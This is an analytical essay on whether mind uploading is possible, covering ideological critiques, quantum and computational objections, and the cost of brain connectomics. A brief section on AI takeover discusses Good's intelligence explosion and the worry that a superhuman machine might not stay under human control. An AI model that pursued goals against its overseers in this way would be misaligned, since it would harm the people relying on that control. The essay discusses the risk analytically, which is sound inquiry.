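Brennan agrees that the label refers to something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections is the first thing a medieval peasant would notice.

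But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, even though it isn't unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Some of Becker's readers make the same mistake. An article on Common Dreams lists Yudkowsky among people committed to faster capitalist growth under tech billionaires, although he wants to shut down the most advanced AI development. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so people with opposite ideologies can support nearly the same policy.

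Not all these groups care much about uploading, either. The Effective Altruism Forum carried an extract from a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider under the title *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*, and the person who categorized it noted that uploading "isn't a common topic of EA conversation".

### What each forecast needs

A forecast depends on uploading only if the predicted event could not happen without it, regardless of who believes the forecast. We can test this by supposing that uploading is impossible and asking whether the event could still happen. We can then ask the same question supposing instead that no software can be conscious.

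| Forecast | Needs uploads? | Needs conscious software? | Needs neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal immortality | Yes, for anyone who wants to leave the body | Yes, for the same people | Only if medicine can keep the body alive |
| Astronomical numbers of future lives | No | Yes, for the largest totals | Only for smaller, biological totals |
| An economy of copied workers | Only in Hanson's version | No, though the ethics may depend on it | Yes, if AI can do the work |
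| AI takeover | No | No | Yes |
| Human replacement by AI | No | Only if the replacement is meant to be good | Yes, as a bare prediction |
| Rapid AI-driven science | No | No | Yes |

**Personal immortality.** Jones distinguishes between repairing an aging body and escaping from it. Escape requires an upload, and the upload must be conscious, because otherwise nobody would be there to enjoy the extra years. Repair doesn't require uploading, so Kurzweil could still hope for "longevity escape velocity" if uploading proved impossible. This is the point at which each year of medical progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life, and he expects it by 2029. Jones finds the medical record discouraging, particularly the failure to cure the diseases that destroy old people's brains, but this is an objection to Kurzweil's medical forecast, not to uploading. Repair would also give Kurzweil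 less than he wants, because it wouldn't solve his complaint that people have "no backup".

**Astronomical numbers of future lives.** Bostrom's larger total, 10³⁸ minds at any one time, depends on software being conscious, but the minds could all be AIs rather than uploads.

Becker's argument about energy does not reduce Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ minds. Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that if energy use grew by 3 percent a year, people would be using all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years. About a thousand years later they would need the entire output of the Sun, and a few thousand years after that, everything in the observable universe. This is a sound argument against perpetual growth, but Bostrom calculated how many minds a fixed number of stars could support, so a civilization that stopped growing at that size would still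 contain that many.

If software can't be conscious, only Bostrom's biological total of 10²³ is left. Becker's objections to space settlement then matter much more, because the whole population would have bodies, and radiation and poisonous soil are serious problems for settlers with bodies.

**An economy of copied workers.** Hanson's version needs uploading because his ems are uploads by definition. His reasoning about wages doesn't, because cheap copies of an AI accountant would push down pay just as cheap ems would. Proof that uploading is impossible could still make an economy of copied workers less likely. If someone gives it a 50 percent chance, with 40 points from AI workers and 10 from uploads, the proof would lower that estimate by at most 10 points.

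Whether the copies are conscious affects the ethics of using them but not their effect on wages. In *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, Becker asked Riley why a data center full of Einsteins would work for its owner. If the owner threatens to turn them off, he said, "now you've got a slave". That objection is grave if the Einsteins are conscious, but much weaker if they aren't.

**AI takeover.** In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Becker quotes, described a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who fear a takeover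 doubt that it would be. None of this involves scanning a brain. Cogburn's *The Simulation That Failed* describes Kurzweil, Moravec and Bostrom as preaching "the gospel of uploading and AI intelligence", but someone who rejects uploading has as much reason as before to worry about AI.

To rebut the takeover argument by denying that AI can be conscious, a critic would have to show that only a conscious system can pursue the kind of goals that make an AI dangerous. Jones recalls that a decade ago almost anyone discussing AGI would have assumed it had some kind of consciousness, which would underpin its motives. On that assumption, an AI without consciousness would have no motives and so would not take over. But a chess program can beat its opponent by reliably working toward checkmate, without feeling any desire to win.

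**Human replacement by AI.** Hanson now argues that AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants", and that natural selection favors those who support their descendants, however strange they are. His argument doesn't require the AIs to be copies of particular people. Predicting replacement requires only that AI can take over what humans do. But welcoming it for the sake of the new minds, as Beff does, requires believing that they will be conscious.

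In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review of Becker's book and one other, the astronomer Milan Ćirković quotes Hanson approvingly and adds that new forms of life don't have to drive out the old. Microbes that can't use oxygen survived the arrival of those that can, and birds and lizards still live alongside mammals. This answers the claim that AI must exterminate humanity simply because it is the next step in evolution, but not Yudkowsky's fear, which rests on what a superhuman AI would pursue and be able to do.

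**Rapid AI-driven science.** Good wrote in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer would bring "an explosive development in science". He thought this likely by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million. He was wrong about the date, but the mechanism he described doesn't require uploads or conscious machines. Neither does the rapid progress in biology that Amodei hopes for, since a cure would work just as well if an unconscious AI discovered it.

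### "Cannot" and "should not"

Whether uploading is possible is a separate question from whether it would be good. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made this point about medical immortality in a lecture described in Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024). He said that if medical immortality turns out to be impossible, that alone won't make it a bad thing to want.

Critics often conflate the claim that a future is impossible with the claim that it would be bad. Becker told Hendrix that the agenda of the tech billionaires and their political allies is "not possible and not good for most people". He may be right about both, but each claim needs different evidence. The Conversation's *Could we upload a brain to a computer* treats them separately. It first argues that because brains evolved, there is no reason to expect them to follow digital logic as computers do.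 It then asks whether an impossible dream could do harm.

An online debate over the claim that uploads are impossible shows how the confusion arises. The critic who began it had four objections:

1. Nobody can measure every molecule in a body without destroying it, and a less detailed record probably wouldn't be enough.
2. No general method can prove that two complex programs will always behave alike, so nobody could check an upload against the original.
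3. People change, and without an agreed account of the self, nobody could tell whether an upload was developing normally or malfunctioning.
4. Whoever ran the servers might torture uploads whose opinions they disliked.

The first objection, if sound, could show that uploading is impossible. The second and third would show only that nobody could be sure an upload had succeeded. The fourth assumes that uploads exist and can suffer.

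The critic defended combining them by saying that a rough solution to one problem makes the next harder. That is a fair defense of the first three, because a cruder scan would be harder to check, but it doesn't apply to the fourth, because the threat of torture doesn't make a brain any harder to scan. Another participant thought the combination also made the critic less convincing, like a theologian who offers a shaky proof of God and then dwells on how terrible a godless world would be, leaving listeners to wonder whether the theologian is relying on fear instead of argument.

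The same critic had heard people declare that biology was finished, and took them to be hoping for it. One person replied that they might only have been predicting it. This person expected AI to wipe out biological humans, was unhappy about it, and was working to prevent it. Similarly, the race ending of *AI 2027* doesn't show that Kokotajlo and his colleagues want humanity to die out. Hopes can distort forecasts, so it is reasonable to look harder at a prediction that suits the person making it, but the prediction may still be right.

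Bad motives don't make a claim false either. Becker told Truthdig that these ideas appeal to billionaires because they excuse what the billionaires already want to do. That might explain why billionaires believe the ideas, but it has no bearing on whether a brain can be copied. Farrell points to the sociologist Max Weber's theory that fear of damnation made Calvinists work hard and save, which helped create modern capitalism. If Weber was right, capitalism is still real even though fear of hell helped create it. Becker recognizes this in his interview with Riley, where he says he considers Kurzweil sincere but deluded, and that even if every billionaire were lying, it would still be important to show that the ideas are nonsense.

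Ćirković makes the mistake in the other direction. He accuses Becker of stoking jealousy of Silicon Valley's success, pushing radical socialism, and being "kept" by a foundation grant. Even if all of that were true, Kurzweil's robots would still have no way to read a memory. Ćirković never addresses Becker's objections to uploading.

### Power and attention

Ćirković has a better argument when he writes that Becker contradicts himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. Nobody needs insurance against vampires, however dangerous they would be, because they don't exist.

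This works against someone who fears the impossible thing itself. But people can do great harm in pursuit of something that doesn't exist, as when witch hunts killed people. Becker complained to Hendrix that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, want to deal with climate change by building AGI to find a solution, which means using more energy in the meantime. If AGI never arrives, that energy use will have added emissions without producing the solution. The complaint is consistent with Becker's doubts about AGI, and is stronger if they are justified.

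Some of the critique doesn't depend on a claim of impossibility. Becker writes that "setting the terms of conversations about the future carries power in the present", and Farrell offers evidence that a small community has set those terms. He reports, from private conversations that readers can't check, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to begin improving itself in a continuing loop before long. He says this expectation was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips for training AI. He also cites public research finding that Google DeepMind's papers attract more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined. He adds that the leading AI companies hold most of the data about what their systems can do, so outsiders depend on them for the facts they would need to disagree.

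Critics also say that these forecasts draw attention away from more urgent problems. Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* lists global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war as examples from Becker's book. Jones cites the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who similarly argues that extreme scenarios distract from the problems new technologies are already causing.

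The charge of distraction is more plausible for some problems than for others. Brennan notes that 80,000 Hours, a career advice group within effective altruism, rates nuclear security among the best ways to improve the long-term future, and that large effective altruist funders support work for both present and future people. The charge is more plausible for climate change, which Farrell says leading longtermists regard as a minor setback compared with AI. Even there, Brennan thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone within 30 years will put it first whether or not they care about future generations. If that belief is reasonable, attention to AI is not a distraction, so this part of the critique depends on whether the forecasts are true. The complaint about power doesn't depend on that, because even a correct forecast would not entitle its makers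 to decide what everyone else should do about it.

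## Do the laws of physics rule it out

To show that uploading is physically impossible, a critic must name a law and show that it blocks something an upload needs. Practical obstacles are not enough, because anyone can answer them by imagining a future full of brain-scanning nanorobots, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. He thinks people who expect uploading are only taking conventional physics and neuroscience to their logical conclusion, so those who call it a fantasy have to explain "what it is about the physical universe that makes it a fantasy". Critics have proposed quantum limits on copying, mathematical limits on computation, the chaos of brain activity, and the way analog hardware ties what it learns to its particular parts.

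### Copying a quantum state

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would exclude each other in everyday life. The simplest example is a qubit, whose state is

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

where α and β fix the probabilities that a measurement will give 0 or 1. The measurement gives only one of those results, and the rest of the information about α and β disappears.

According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical procedure can take a system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The proof is short. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly onto a blank qubit. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to a combination of the two must be the same combination of what it does to each. Given the qubit above, it produces

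α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

But two independent copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These match only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails on every genuine superposition.

The no-cloning theorem doesn't stop people from copying books or computer files, although these also consist of quantum particles. A photocopier has to reproduce the letters on a page, not the quantum state of the ink. The theorem therefore matters to uploading only if a mind depends on an exact quantum state that nobody knows how to prepare.

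Even if a mind depended on an unknown quantum state, the no-cloning theorem would not rule out transferring it. In quantum teleportation, a sender and a receiver each hold one of a pair of entangled particles, which share a joint quantum state. The sender measures the original together with their particle and sends the result as ordinary bits, which the receiver uses to recreate the original state with the other particle. As Aaronson stresses, the sender's measurement destroys the original. Such a mind could not be backed up or branch, but it could in principle be transferred to another quantum device. An ordinary computer could not hold it, because no measurement can turn an unknown quantum state into a complete list of bits.

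### Quantum states in a warm brain

The best-known theory on which the mind does depend on quantum states comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. They call it orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. It concerns microtubules, hollow cylinders of a protein called tubulin that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Penrose and Hameroff propose that tubulins in the brain's neurons enter a shared superposition and perform a quantum computation. The superposition then collapses of its own accord after a time

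t = ħ / E_G

where ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics and E_G is a gravitational energy that grows with the amount of matter in superposition. Each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

Most physicists' first doubt is whether a superposition could last long enough in a warm, wet brain. When a particle in two places at once collides with another, the second particle carries away information about where the first one was. For all practical purposes, the first particle is then in one place or the other. This process is called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly it happens.

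When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane 8 nanometers thick. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, all those ions would be on both sides at once. At body temperature, the particles that hit them have a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometers. That is far smaller than the membrane, so a single collision is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. With N ions that each suffer Λ collisions a second, the superposition lasts about

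τ = 1 / (NΛ)

Tegmark calculated that collisions with other ions or with water would destroy a neuron's superposition in 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and that the electrical pull of nearby ions would destroy it in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Even a neuron that moved only one ion would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. He calculated 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules, whereas thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second.

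In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, a reply to Tegmark, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree that superpositions of whole neurons firing are unlikely, but they argue that he tested the wrong model of microtubules. He imagined an electrical disturbance in two places at least 24 nanometers apart, while Orch OR requires atomic nuclei to shift by only about their own width, some ten million times less. They also point out that his formula makes superpositions shorter-lived in the cold, the opposite of what experimenters observe. They calculate that superpositions in microtubules would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if ordered water and gel shield the microtubules.

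Experiments have found shorter times than that. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that in isolated microtubules, absorbed light energy travels about 6.6 nanometers in roughly 10⁻⁸ seconds, in a way that classical hopping does not easily explain. Orch OR originally required 25 milliseconds, 2.5 million times longer. Since 2014 its supporters have also proposed collapses every 10⁻⁷ seconds, about ten times the measured time. But by the formula above, a faster collapse requires more matter, so about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in every ten thousand in the brain, would have to share a single superposition. Ma and Wang conclude that nobody has independently established the required conditions in an intact brain.

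Supporters also cite experiments with anesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave rats a drug that stabilizes microtubules and found that an anesthetic gas took longer to make them unconscious. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, treats such results as evidence for Orch OR. The results do suggest that anesthetics act partly on microtubules, but a drug that stiffens a cell's scaffolding could delay unconsciousness through ordinary chemistry. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls for researchers to measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly. Such measurements would bear on the dispute much more than further anesthesia studies in rats.

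Even if Orch OR is right, the no-cloning theorem would not prevent all of a mind from being copied. If the superpositions collapse many times a second, they can't store a person's memory of a childhood home. That memory must be in something that survives each collapse, and the theorem does not rule out copying it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that quantum theories of consciousness exclude conscious programs on today's computers but not, in principle, on quantum computers. It says the same of a rival theory by Hartmut Neven of Google, in which experience arises when a superposition forms instead of when it collapses. Campero and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a quantum computer counts as non-digital. To exclude every kind of computer, a critic needs Penrose's other claim, that no computer can calculate conscious understanding.

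### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Penrose based that claim on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, and developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He still defends the conclusion in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation that the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026. The argument runs as follows:

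1. Suppose some program F captures every method by which a mathematician can establish truths about whole numbers.
2. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, Gödel's theorem supplies a sentence G that F cannot prove. In effect, G states that F cannot prove G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true, because F indeed cannot prove it.
4. The mathematician has therefore established a truth that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.
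5. So no program captures mathematical understanding.
6. The brain produces that understanding, so it must use a physical process that no program can reproduce.

Most logicians reject the third step. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can usually prove that conditional itself. To go further than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But a program that described a working brain would be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking at it whether it would ever prove a contradiction. A mathematician could therefore be such a program without being able to establish that its sentence G is true.

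Mathematicians may not be consistent. Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on an axiom he took to be a law of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it led to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem does not limit an inconsistent program, which can prove anything. Penrose answers that mathematicians find and correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can know in principle. That may fairly describe ideal mathematics, but an upload would have to reproduce a particular person, mistakes included. A person also makes only a finite number of judgments in a lifetime, and for any finite list there is a program that can produce it. Even a sound version of the argument would therefore allow a simulation that matched everything a mathematician ever said, and would count only against an emulation, which has to reproduce the causes of those statements as well.

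The last step also needs new physics. An ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities that standard quantum mechanics gives, though often very slowly, so it could do the same for a brain that obeyed standard quantum mechanics. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) observes that Penrose and Hameroff must therefore appeal to a new theory of nature, which they hope will come from uniting quantum mechanics with gravity. No such theory is generally accepted. Penrose describes the sort of law that would make uploading impossible, but he has not shown that such a law exists.

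### Chaos and noise

Because the brain is very probably chaotic, errors in a model of it would grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T seconds, then

error after t seconds = starting error × 2^(t/T)

Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a model of a brain double every 10 milliseconds. An error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the measured quantity itself in about 30 doublings, or 0.3 seconds. A scanner a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only ten doublings, or 0.1 seconds. No finite improvement in measurement would keep the upload matching the original for long.

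Aaronson describes how a difference as small as a single photon might affect the brain. The photon shifts a few molecules near one of the channels that let sodium into a neuron. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in response. Neuroscientists don't know how long such an event takes to alter a decision, or how much of the channels' apparent randomness comes from quantum mechanics.

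But the original brain would diverge from itself in the same way if someone could run it twice. A woman who orders tea might have ordered coffee if one more photon had struck her, and she would still have been the same person. An emulation needs to reproduce how likely she is to order coffee, lose her temper or remember her sister's birthday. Climate models can likewise correctly predict that July in London is warmer than January without forecasting the weather on a particular day. An upload may be accurate even if it orders coffee on a day when the original orders tea, but it has failed if it doesn't recognize her sister. The softer test that Sandberg and Bostrom suggested allows for this difference, because it tolerates errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

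Aaronson considers a stronger possibility, which he calls the "freebit picture". Some qubits might have survived from the early universe without leaving any record that scientists could consult, and the no-cloning theorem would prevent anyone from reading their state without disturbing them. If chaos amplified these qubits into human decisions, nobody could calculate even the probabilities of what a person would do. Aaronson is skeptical of the idea, which would require the qubits to reach the brain intact and affect it quickly enough, without having other large effects that a predictor could measure instead. Light left over from the early universe is one candidate, but it would not reach someone at the bottom of a deep mine, who would presumably still be able to make decisions.

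This is the best case that physics makes the brain impossible to copy, and Aaronson accepts that it would rule out true backups. But it would rule out only copies that match the original decision for decision. He says he would no more treat freebits as a person's "true essence" than he would the fatty coating that speeds signals along axons. An upload with a different source of noise could still have the original's memories and character.

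### Learning that dies with the hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described another obstacle in 2022. An ordinary program can run on any suitable machine, so the numbers it has learned can outlast any one machine. Analog chips differ slightly from one another, and learning would adapt each chip's settings to its own imperfections, making them useless on another chip. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as calling such a computation "mortal: it dies with the hardware".

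For example, suppose a connection's effect is its learned setting w multiplied by a gain g, which varies from chip to chip. Chip A has a gain of 0.5 and learns w = 2, so the effect is 1. Copying that setting to chip B, whose gain is 1, would produce an effect of 2, twice what it should be. But an engineer who had also measured both gains could set w = 1 on chip B and get the right effect.

In what Hinton calls mortal computation, the settings are useless without the hardware details, but that doesn't rule out recording both. In a brain, the settings are roughly the strengths of the synapses, and the hardware details are whatever else determines how each cell responds. A recording of the synapses alone couldn't be used to reproduce the brain's computation, which is one reason an emulation needs more than a connectome. Hinton also suggested training new hardware to imitate the outputs of the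 old, a method called distillation. Doing this with a person would produce a simulation, not an emulation.

Other writers have turned Hinton's observation into a stronger claim. In Ororbia and Friston's *Mortal Computation* (2023), a mortal computation is inseparable from the material that carries it out. That is only a definition, and someone would still have to show that brains fit it. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* acknowledges that the concept so far has only a negative definition, under which a computation is mortal if it is not immortal.

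Wang (2026) argues in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* that brains fit the description of mortal computation. He thinks replacing neurons with equivalent silicon parts is conceivable but that the laws of nature don't allow it. An artificial part might match a neuron's electrical signals for a while, but not its molecular responses, its connections to blood vessels and supporting cells, or the way it wears out. One objection is that, by this reasoning, the normal turnover of the brain's material would kill everyone. Wang answers that a living brain renews itself from within and so preserves its own individual organization, which an engineer would disrupt from outside.

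That is a real difference, but Wang doesn't name a law of physics that prevents an artificial part from responding to chemical signals, adjusting to its neighbors and wearing out as a neuron does. If a part did all this, the brain's organization would continue, unless it matters that the part was manufactured. Wang's claim that consciousness requires such processes belongs with the arguments about living tissue and special hardware.

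### What survives a change of temperature

Everyday life suggests that an upload would not need to copy anything microscopic exactly. When a woman walks out of a cool room into the sun, eats lunch and drinks a cup of coffee, her brain's temperature and chemistry change slightly, and by evening its molecules are in a completely different arrangement. She still has the same memories, skills and temperament. Whatever makes her that person must have survived these changes, so it can't be the exact position, speed or quantum state of her molecules. If so, a scanner could record it without measuring every molecule exactly.

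The size of the disturbance is easy to estimate at a synapse. Take one 400 nanometers across. Water molecules at body temperature wander with a diffusion coefficient D of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ square meters per second, and they take a time of about L²/6D to wander a distance L:

(4 × 10⁻⁷)² ÷ (6 × 3 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶ seconds

The water in a synapse rearranges itself in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. A synapse can keep its strength for a day while its water rearranges roughly ten billion times, or a hundred million times if crowded tissue slows the water a hundredfold, so the arrangement of the water cannot store the memory.

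At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the typical energy of thermal jostling is 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Moving one sodium ion through the 0.1-volt change in Tegmark's model of a firing neuron takes 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, only about four times as much, so heat can easily disturb a single ion or make a channel flicker. But a spike moves about a million ions, which takes nearly four million times the thermal energy, so random jostling will not undo it.

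Critics answer that molecular details do affect thinking. Warming a brain by one degree gives it a fever, which can affect thinking, even though the same change in a room may make no difference. If every detail has some influence, the errors from each approximation in the model will add up, and the upload's behavior will move further from the person's.

Fever changes how a person thinks, but their usual way of thinking returns when it passes. The example shows that temperature influences a mind, but not that temperature stores it. An emulation would need to represent the brain's temperature and its effects, but not the motion of every molecule.

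The worry about accumulating errors is more serious. Thermal jostling pushes molecules in random directions, so much of its effect averages out, but a modeling error can push everything the same way. If a scan overestimated the strength of every excitatory synapse by 5 percent, the upload might have seizures. Living brains also correct themselves, for example by weakening synapses when activity stays too high, and a model that left out these corrections would drift even if it started from a perfect scan. So although people survive small random disturbances in a working brain, they might not survive every approximation an engineer might make. But a better model would drift less. Drift would make uploading physically impossible only if some law kept the errors larger than the variations people already live through, and nobody has proposed such a law.

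Even very small features can survive disturbance. DNA keeps its sequence through a lifetime of jostling, although each letter is less than a nanometer across. If memories depend on molecular changes that are just as small and stable, physics would allow a scanner to record them. Whether anyone could build that scanner is a question about measurement.

### What physics excludes

Known physics does not rule out recording the brain's stable structure to a finite precision and running a model of it. It does prevent anyone from perfectly copying a brain's unknown quantum state or exactly predicting everything a person will do. Uploading would be physically impossible if survival required either of these, but people survive even though their quantum state changes from one moment to the next.

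New physics might rule out uploading a mind to a computer. If experiments showed that thinking relies on long-lived quantum states, an upload might need a quantum computer. If they showed that thinking relies on a process no computer can calculate, as Penrose believes, no computer of any kind could run an upload, although a different sort of machine that used the same process might.

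## Can a human brain be recorded in enough detail

Even if physics allows a scanner to record a brain's stable structure, a critic can argue that nobody will ever build one that is good enough or cheap enough. The critic would have to identify either a detail that a mind depends on and no instrument can capture, or a reason the price can never fall far enough. The fruit fly is the largest animal whose brain anyone has fully mapped, synapse by synapse. A human scan would probably begin with the same methods.

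### From brain to wiring map

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometers wide. Axons can be as thin as 50 nanometers, and some run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometers apart. Researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometers on a side so they can follow every axon and find every synapse, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

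Researchers first preserve the brain by pumping chemicals through an animal's blood vessels as it dies. They then remove the brain and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes visible to an electron microscope. They can cut the brain into sections 30 to 100 nanometers thick, collect them on tape or a silicon wafer, and image each one. Alternatively, they can image the exposed face of the block, remove a layer as thin as 5 nanometers with a beam of ions, and image the new face. The ion beam gives finer detail in depth but destroys each layer, whereas researchers can go back to sections on a wafer and stain them for something they missed. This would be important for uploading because each person has only one brain to scan.

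Software then aligns the images and traces the cells. One type of program, a flood-filling network, starts at a single pixel and finds the others that belong to the same cell. An axon one millimeter long crosses 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometers thick, so a program that went wrong once in 10,000 sections would make five mistakes per millimeter. Some mistakes split one neuron into pieces, and others merge two neurons into one. Correcting them by hand is called proofreading.

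X-ray microscopes could reduce the amount of slicing, because X-rays pass through tissue several millimeters thick. Under special laboratory conditions, these microscopes have resolved individual synapses. A consortium called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain this way, but with voxels 300 nanometers wide, each with 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometer voxel. The images should show where cells lie and where long fibers run, but the consortium has no plans to resolve synapses.

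### The missing molecules

Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. The images don't show which receptors detect a chemical signal or which ion channels make a neuron more or less ready to fire, so two synapses that look alike might have different effects. The images also tend to miss gap junctions, channels about 2 nanometers wide that carry electrical current directly between neurons.

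Expansion microscopy recovers some of this information. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, so an ordinary light microscope can show details that would otherwise be too small. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a version called LICONN, which enlarges mouse brain tissue about 16 times in each direction. It resolves details of about 20 nanometers sideways and 50 nanometers in depth, and antibodies can mark particular proteins in the same tissue. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimeter took 6.5 hours on standard equipment.

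Another group has labeled more than 20 proteins in a single specimen, but a mouse brain contains at least 500 kinds of peptide, short chains of amino acids that include many of the brain's chemical signals. Nobody has tried to expand anything near the size of a human brain, and uneven swelling could distort the map.

Expansion also makes it possible to read molecular "barcodes". A virus carries genes into the neurons, and each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins. Software then matches the pieces of a broken axon by their markers instead of their shape. With 18 such proteins, the research organization E11 Bio made automatic tracing in mouse tissue eight times more accurate. But only living neurons can make the proteins, so a person would need the virus before death to have a barcoded scan. The best method of delivering such genes through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20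 percent of brain cells.

A scan may not need to record every molecule, because software can sometimes infer them from structure. The LICONN team trained a program to predict the positions of several synaptic proteins from shape alone, and its predictions were accurate on images not used in training. In FlyWire, an online project to map an adult fly's brain, researchers have assigned a main neurotransmitter, the chemical a neuron releases to signal others, to most of the neurons. A critic who relies on missing molecules has to find one that affects the mind but can't be labeled or inferred from the rest of the scan. Nobody has yet identified such a molecule, but one could exist, because it is not known which details an emulation needs.

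### The brains on the map

| Brain | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete since 1986, with about ten more maps since |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | Complete since 2023 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | Complete since 2024 |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete, with journal publication in 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofread map still to come |
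| Mouse | About 120,000 in the sample | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | About 16,000 in the sample | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, about 0.00008 percent of the brain |

The newest complete map in the table is of the male fly. HHMI Janelia, the research campus that led the project, released a first version with *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). The journal Cell published the map in September 2026. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace signals from the eyes to the legs. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) count 125 million connections and call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

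Mapping even a fly's nervous system takes a great deal of work. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for an earlier fly map, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that reconstructing the male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron.

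The mouse and human samples are much less finished than the fly maps. Software has traced the cells and found 523 million synapses in the mouse sample and about 150 million in the human one. But by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the mouse neurons, and the first release of the human sample included 104 proofread cells.

### The sum for a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters. At 10 nanometers per voxel, there are 100,000 voxels along each millimeter and 10¹⁵ in each cubic millimeter:

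1.2 × 10⁶ mm³ × 10¹⁵ voxels per mm³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

That many pixels would be enough to photograph the entire surface of the Earth, oceans included, with each pixel less than a millimeter wide.

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones. Allowing for sample changes and downtime, each can record at most about 200 million voxels per second over the long run:

1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 190,000 years

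Imaging a human brain would take 19,000 microscopes ten years, though Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an outside estimate of 30,000. They put the cost of running one such microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, so running 19,000 for ten years would cost between $1.7 trillion and $8.3 trillion. The same calculation for a mouse brain, which nobody has yet imaged in this way, gives 80 microscope-years, or four years with twenty machines.

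Storage is a smaller problem. At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about 15 percent of the world's estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. The web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives about half as much, which would be consistent with one byte per voxel. One compression method shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128 without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes. If the scan took a year, the compressed data would arrive at about 5 terabits per second. The particle detectors at CERN already transmit about 400 terabits per second after filtering.

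Proofreading is much worse. Reviewers of the human sample spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron:

3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

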